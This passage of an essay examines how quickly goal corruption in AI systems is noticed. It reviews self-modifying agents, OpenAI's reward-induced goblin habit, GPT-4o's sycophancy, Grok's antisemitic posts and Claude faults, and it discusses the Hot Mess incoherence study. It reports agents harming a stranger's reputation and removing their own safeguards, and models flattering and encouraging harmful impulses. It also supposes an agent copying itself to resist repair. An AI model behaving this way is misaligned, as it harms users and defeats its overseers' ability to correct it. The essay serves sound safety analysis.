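Willison's account doesn't attribute any line of the file to the agent or its operator, or establish that the agent ever changed its instructions. Willison thought the post looked like something an OpenClaw agent might produce unaided, but noted that an operator could easily have prompted it while staying in full control. The operator later contacted Shambaugh anonymously, so a person was responsible for running the agent, but that doesn't show who decided on the attack.

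How to classify the incident depends on the answer. If the operator asked for the post, a person used a tool to attack someone. If the operator had only written combative instructions, the agent carried them further than most people would think reasonable. It would count as drift through self-modification only if the agent had written the relevant lines itself. A dated history of the file showing who made each change, together with the operator's messages from the same days, could settle this. Without those records, the case shows that an agent can harm a stranger's reputation over a trivial dispute, but it shouldn't count as an example of a corrupted goal.

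### Which side the record favours

The evidence so far favours the view that small errors do limited damage. Most of the Darwin Gödel Machine's bad self-edits produced agents that didn't work, which the system discarded. None of the studies found an agent that acquired a lasting new goal and defended it against its developers. Contrary to Omohundro's prediction, the agents that drifted also did little to protect their original goals, and they removed their own safeguards apparently without noticing. An agent that doesn't protect a good goal might not protect a corrupted one either, which would make it easier to correct.

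There is less support for the idea that agents will catch their own mistakes. The systems' own checks failed to catch the perfect score, the edits that passed the tests and the rules about sharing private information. People found them by reading the code or running a comparison that the agent had no part in.

The record is also short. If none of the 80 edits in one run had damaged a goal, the true rate could still be as high as one in 27 at the usual 95% confidence level, and small risks add up over many edits. The tasks were mostly brief, with a clear end and little to gain from planning around people. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers still judge such agents largely by single tasks, which is a poor measure of what a retained change does later.

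Most importantly, the underlying model usually stayed the same. When a fixed model follows a bad rule in a file, deleting the rule is at least a partial fix, although Tallam's experiment suggests that memories can preserve some of its effect. Shao and colleagues, however, tested models that trained themselves on self-generated tasks. These models became steadily less safe, even when the training data contained nothing openly harmful. This process was milder than the training on insecure code that causes emergent misalignment, because nobody had chosen bad examples. Later safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before the self-training.

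## Whether a corrupted goal is noticed in time

Researchers found most of the faults in self-modifying agents because they were looking for them. A company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users has to notice faults it isn't expecting. Yudkowsky predicted in 2001 that blatant failures would come well before silent ones. Several AI companies have since published dated accounts of faults in their products, which allow a rough check of his prediction.

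### OpenAI's goblins

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that ChatGPT began mentioning goblins unusually often with GPT-5.1, which launched in November 2025. After the launch, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. Nobody was very worried, because a single "goblin" in an answer is harmless.

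The creatures multiplied again in GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at which users were getting them. ChatGPT let people choose a personality, and one of the options, "Nerdy", instructed the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Per answer, goblins were therefore about 78 times as common with that personality as without it:

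(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

The Nerdy instruction explained part of this, but goblins had also become more common from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected its training. Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers to the same task with and without creature words. One reward, meant only to encourage the Nerdy style, stood out because it tended to score answers with goblins or gremlins higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

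OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present. But as mentions of goblins became more common in Nerdy answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the instruction. OpenAI thinks a feedback loop helped the habit spread. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned goblins more often. Developers then used some of the model's answers as examples for further training. When OpenAI searched the examples it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, it found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins. The model had also developed a habit of mentioning raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

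OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy personality. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction telling the model not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction suppressed the habit but didn't remove it from the model's weights. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, people outside the company spotted the instruction after the release, and OpenAI published its explanation the following week. The explanation included a command that removes the instruction, for users who wanted the model to mention goblins again.

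*The goblins are the paperclips*, a forum essay, argues that this was Bostrom's paperclip dynamic at work in a real product, without the autonomous goals and the drive to acquire resources. But those two features make the paperclip maximiser dangerous. A real goblin maximiser would have put goblins in every sentence, whereas GPT-5.5 had picked up a verbal habit. The case is more useful as evidence about detection. The fault was visible in plain text, and anyone could measure it by searching for a word, as OpenAI had done in November. The company still took about four months to find the cause, and by then the next model had inherited the habit.

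### A flattering update that testers had doubted

OpenAI had reacted much faster a year earlier. On Friday 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model flatter people, encourage their anger and urge them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company knew there was a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

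In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI blamed a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. In effect, the designers had given the parts of the goal the wrong weights.

Automated tests of the ChatGPT update had looked good, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up an internal channel to discuss the problem. People therefore noticed the fault before the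 release, but their managers gave more weight to the favourable numbers.

OpenAI withdrew the blatantly sycophantic version within days, but the rollback only restored a version from late March. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those included the March version, which OpenAI kept because it was better at mathematics, science and coding. It stayed in use for at least four months, and a less flattering default model arrived only in August. The journalists found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. The cases don't establish how much any one update contributed, but Altman had already received strange emails from users in March.

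### Grok's sixteen hours

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. According to xAI, a change to code upstream of the chatbot at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July accidentally restored some old instructions, including that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and that it should reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. xAI said these lines led Grok to ignore its core values to be engaging, and to reinforce any hate speech already in a thread.

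xAI said it noticed the replies that morning and experimented with the instructions to find which ones were responsible. The change had been live for 16 hours when the company disabled the chatbot. It then removed the old code and reorganised the system.

There are reasons to doubt that this account, in which a few stray sentences turned a working chatbot into a source of Nazi propaganda overnight, is complete. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI had deliberately told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Engadget notes that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting, which is hard to reconcile with a bot that merely echoed its users. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* called the explanation "a flimsy excuse" and pointed out that the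 revised instructions still allowed politically incorrect claims if Grok could back them with evidence. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts* reports that the historian Angus Johnston called xAI's and Musk's explanations "easily falsified".

The code change could still have been the trigger, since the worst posts came within a day of it. The deliberate edit may have pushed Grok in one direction while the code change accidentally removed some of its limits. In that case, the failure was only partly accidental and began several days before the 16-hour period xAI gave.

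X users had caught an earlier change to Grok just as quickly. According to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025), someone made an unauthorised edit to its instructions at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May. For a few hours that day, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about things like baseball statistics. The edit was deliberate, so it wasn't goal corruption, but it is another example of the public quickly noticing bizarre answers.

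### Loud faults and quiet ones

Users also notice when a product gets worse at its job, but companies find those complaints harder to interpret. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code, its programming agent, to delete older reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Willison (2026) singled out the resulting bug, which made the agent delete it again at every later turn, so that Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug 15 days later. It had also lowered the agent's default reasoning effort in early March, which made the complaints harder to sort out. Anthropic said it couldn't at first tell the reports from ordinary variation in feedback, and that neither its own use of the product nor its tests reproduced the problems.

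Some faults leave no obvious trace in a model's answers. A technical error gave reward code access to Claude Mythos Preview's written reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, and it went unnoticed long enough to affect Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 too. Anthropic was unsure how much this had changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thought it might have affected the model's ability to keep secrets.

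| Change | Effect | Time until found | Who found it | How it was undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised edit to Grok's instructions, May 2025 | "White genocide" in unrelated replies | Hours | X users | The replies stopped that day, and xAI promised to review future edits |
| Old instructions restored to Grok by a code change, July 2025 | Antisemitic and pro-Nazi posts | Hours (live for 16) | X users, and xAI by its own account | xAI disabled the bot and removed the old code |
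| New mix of rewards for GPT-4o, April 2025 | Flattery and encouragement of harmful impulses | Before release by testers, then two days after full release | Expert testers, then users | OpenAI restored the March version, which was also sycophantic |
| Bug in Claude Code, March 2026 | Forgetful, repetitive answers | Fixed after 15 days | Users | Anthropic corrected the code |
| Reward for a "Nerdy" style, 2025–26 | Goblins and other creatures | Habit measured in November, cause found about four months later | Users and staff | OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, then suppressed the habit in GPT-5.5 by instruction |
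| Reward code able to see Claude's reasoning | Uncertain | Not before it had affected three models | Anthropic | The models had already trained on the affected episodes |

How quickly people found a fault depended mostly on how much they had to read before it became obvious. A single post praising Hitler was enough to show that something was wrong with Grok. The goblins were harder to notice because the fault was how often they appeared, so somebody had to think of counting them. With the exposed reasoning, no single answer would have revealed the error. The amount of harm a fault could do had little to do with how quickly people found it. Grok's posts were both vile and conspicuous, but other serious faults can be hard to notice.

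Having many users doesn't solve this problem. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the flattering update, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. If each of them read 20 answers a week and one answer in a million contained dangerous advice, the model would give such advice 10,000 times a week, but the average person would see it once in about 960 years. Each victim would have an isolated bad experience, and nobody would see a pattern unless someone collected the reports.

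The table also leaves out every fault that nobody has found, so it makes detection look quicker than it is. OpenAI made a mistake similar to the exposure of Claude's reasoning. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, OpenAI discovered the mistake only after building a system to detect it and running that system over past training. Even OpenAI's reversed GPT-2 reward, a very obvious fault, ran until morning because everyone was asleep.

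This evidence partly supports Yudkowsky's prediction. As he expected, the faults that changed behaviour most were the easiest to see. But he also expected several dozen obvious cases of corrupted goals before one that went unnoticed, and the exposed reasoning came after only a handful of obvious incidents, although nobody has shown that it damaged a model's goals.

### Does a damaged system stay capable?

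GPT-4o, Grok and GPT-5.5 all kept their abilities when their behaviour went wrong. But a catastrophe would probably take a long series of competent actions towards the same harmful goal, not just a single reply, which is all it takes to flatter someone. If damaged or badly trained systems tend to fail erratically, they may be more likely to cause accidents than to carry out a plan.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of failure is more common. They asked models the same questions many times, usually at least 30, and split the errors into two parts:

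error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. Suppose a waterworks should add 10 units of chlorine. One controller always adds 13, while another adds 7 half the time and 13 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 9. The first controller's error is all bias, since it behaves as if it were aiming at the wrong target. The second controller's error is all variance, because its doses average 10. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first controller and 1 for the second.

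Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two of OpenAI's reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. The same was true when they compared answers to the same question with longer and shorter reasoning, so the pattern doesn't seem to arise only because harder questions usually need more reasoning. The answers with longer reasoning were about as accurate as the others.

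The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate test, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

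The forum writer RobertM strongly criticised that conclusion in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objecting that the paper measures incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance and ignores the error's size. By that measure, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is extremely incoherent even though it almost never fails, while a broken program that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent. RobertM also thought the paper assumed that models would not hide their aims. The researchers replied that such a model would show up as bias. They agreed that "coherence" was a confusing word for what they had measured and that some of their writing had overstated the implications for alignment, and they revised the accompanying blog post.

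*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't establish the paper's conclusion. The comparison within questions partly answers this objection, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes the inconsistency, since a model may reason for longer because it is already struggling with the question. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the paper's measure combines failures that have different causes and fixes.

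A fairly incoherent system could still be dangerous if it were capable enough. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* quotes a suggestion by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the study, that a system's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. By that rule, a system with a capability of 100 that applies 20% of it coherently has an effective capability of 20, compared with 9 for a system with a capability of 10 that applies 90% coherently.

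Hägele and colleagues acknowledge the study's main limitation here, which is that they chose tasks where they believed the training objective matched what people wanted. They divide bias into how far the model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what its designers intended. They worry that if the objective is wrong, the second part will dominate as models improve, because better training removes the other errors. A reversed sign is an extreme case. If an AI running a waterworks were trained to contaminate the supply, further training would make it more reliable at doing so.

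The incidents in deployed systems also look more like bias than variance. GPT-4o flattered people consistently, and references to goblins recurred in several models' outputs. This matters for detection because averaging several answers from the same model reduces variance but not bias, as the study confirmed with one of OpenAI's models.

### Repairs that met no resistance

The repairs in the table all depended on people being able to change the system whenever they chose. OpenAI could replace GPT-4o, and xAI could switch Grok off, because neither system resisted. Restoring GPT-4o's earlier version took a full day. In theory, an agent with a damaged goal has a reason to defend it, and a capable one could use that day to copy itself or interfere with the repair. The companies' success so far is therefore weak evidence about faults in agents that plan ways to avoid their operators' control,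 though it is good evidence about faults in chatbots.

Restoring an old version also works only if that version doesn't have the fault. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored was already too flattering. The problem gets worse when developers train new models on the outputs of old ones, as happened with the goblins, because a bad model's answers can remain in the training data after the company deletes the model. Redwood Research worries that faults will be hard to remove because later models may inherit them from their predecessors.

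These mistakes may become more common as companies hand more development over to AI systems. Redwood Research's review quotes a warning that these systems mainly try to do well in ways that training might check, so they seem likely to miss errors like the exposed reasoning. For example, an AI that writes code to pass tests has little reason to stop reward code from seeing a model's reasoning if no test checks for this.

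Faults are also more likely to get through when AI systems write more code than people can review. Suppose one change in 10,000 to a company's training code contains a quiet fault, and human reviewers catch 90% of the faults in the changes they read. If the company makes 100 changes a day and people read them all, a fault gets through about once in 1,000 days. If AI systems raise the number to 1,000 changes a day and people still read only 100, a fault gets through about every 11 days. AI reviewers could catch many of the extra faults, and Codex did help OpenAI find the reward behind the goblins. But a reviewer built on the same model as the programmer may miss the same faults. If a fault has already changed what that model pursues, it could affect both the new code and the review.

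### What a useful record of faults would contain

The public record consists mostly of faults that were embarrassing or that companies chose to disclose. To test the claim that serious faults become obvious early, developers would have to log every unintended change they found in a model's training, code or instructions, including those caught before release. Each entry would need to record when the fault entered, when the first sign appeared and when somebody understood the cause. It should also say who found the fault, how much harm it could have done, whether the model stayed capable, and whether later models inherited the fault.

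Developers could estimate how many faults they miss by having two teams search the same training run separately. Suppose one team finds 20 faults and the other finds 15. If 10 faults appear on both lists, the usual estimate of the total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain. If only three appear on both lists, the estimated total is 100, and about 68 remain. This method assumes that all faults are equally easy to find, so it would underestimate the number of subtle ones. To correct for that, a third group could plant harmless faults of varying subtlety, such as a small reward for using an unusual word, and measure how many the teams found and how long they took.

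The optimists would have a good case if developers consistently found the most harmful faults soonest, and if detection didn't slow down as models became more capable. If faults went unnoticed for longer with each generation, or if more of them passed into the next model before anyone understood them, developers would be losing the early warning that the optimists rely on.
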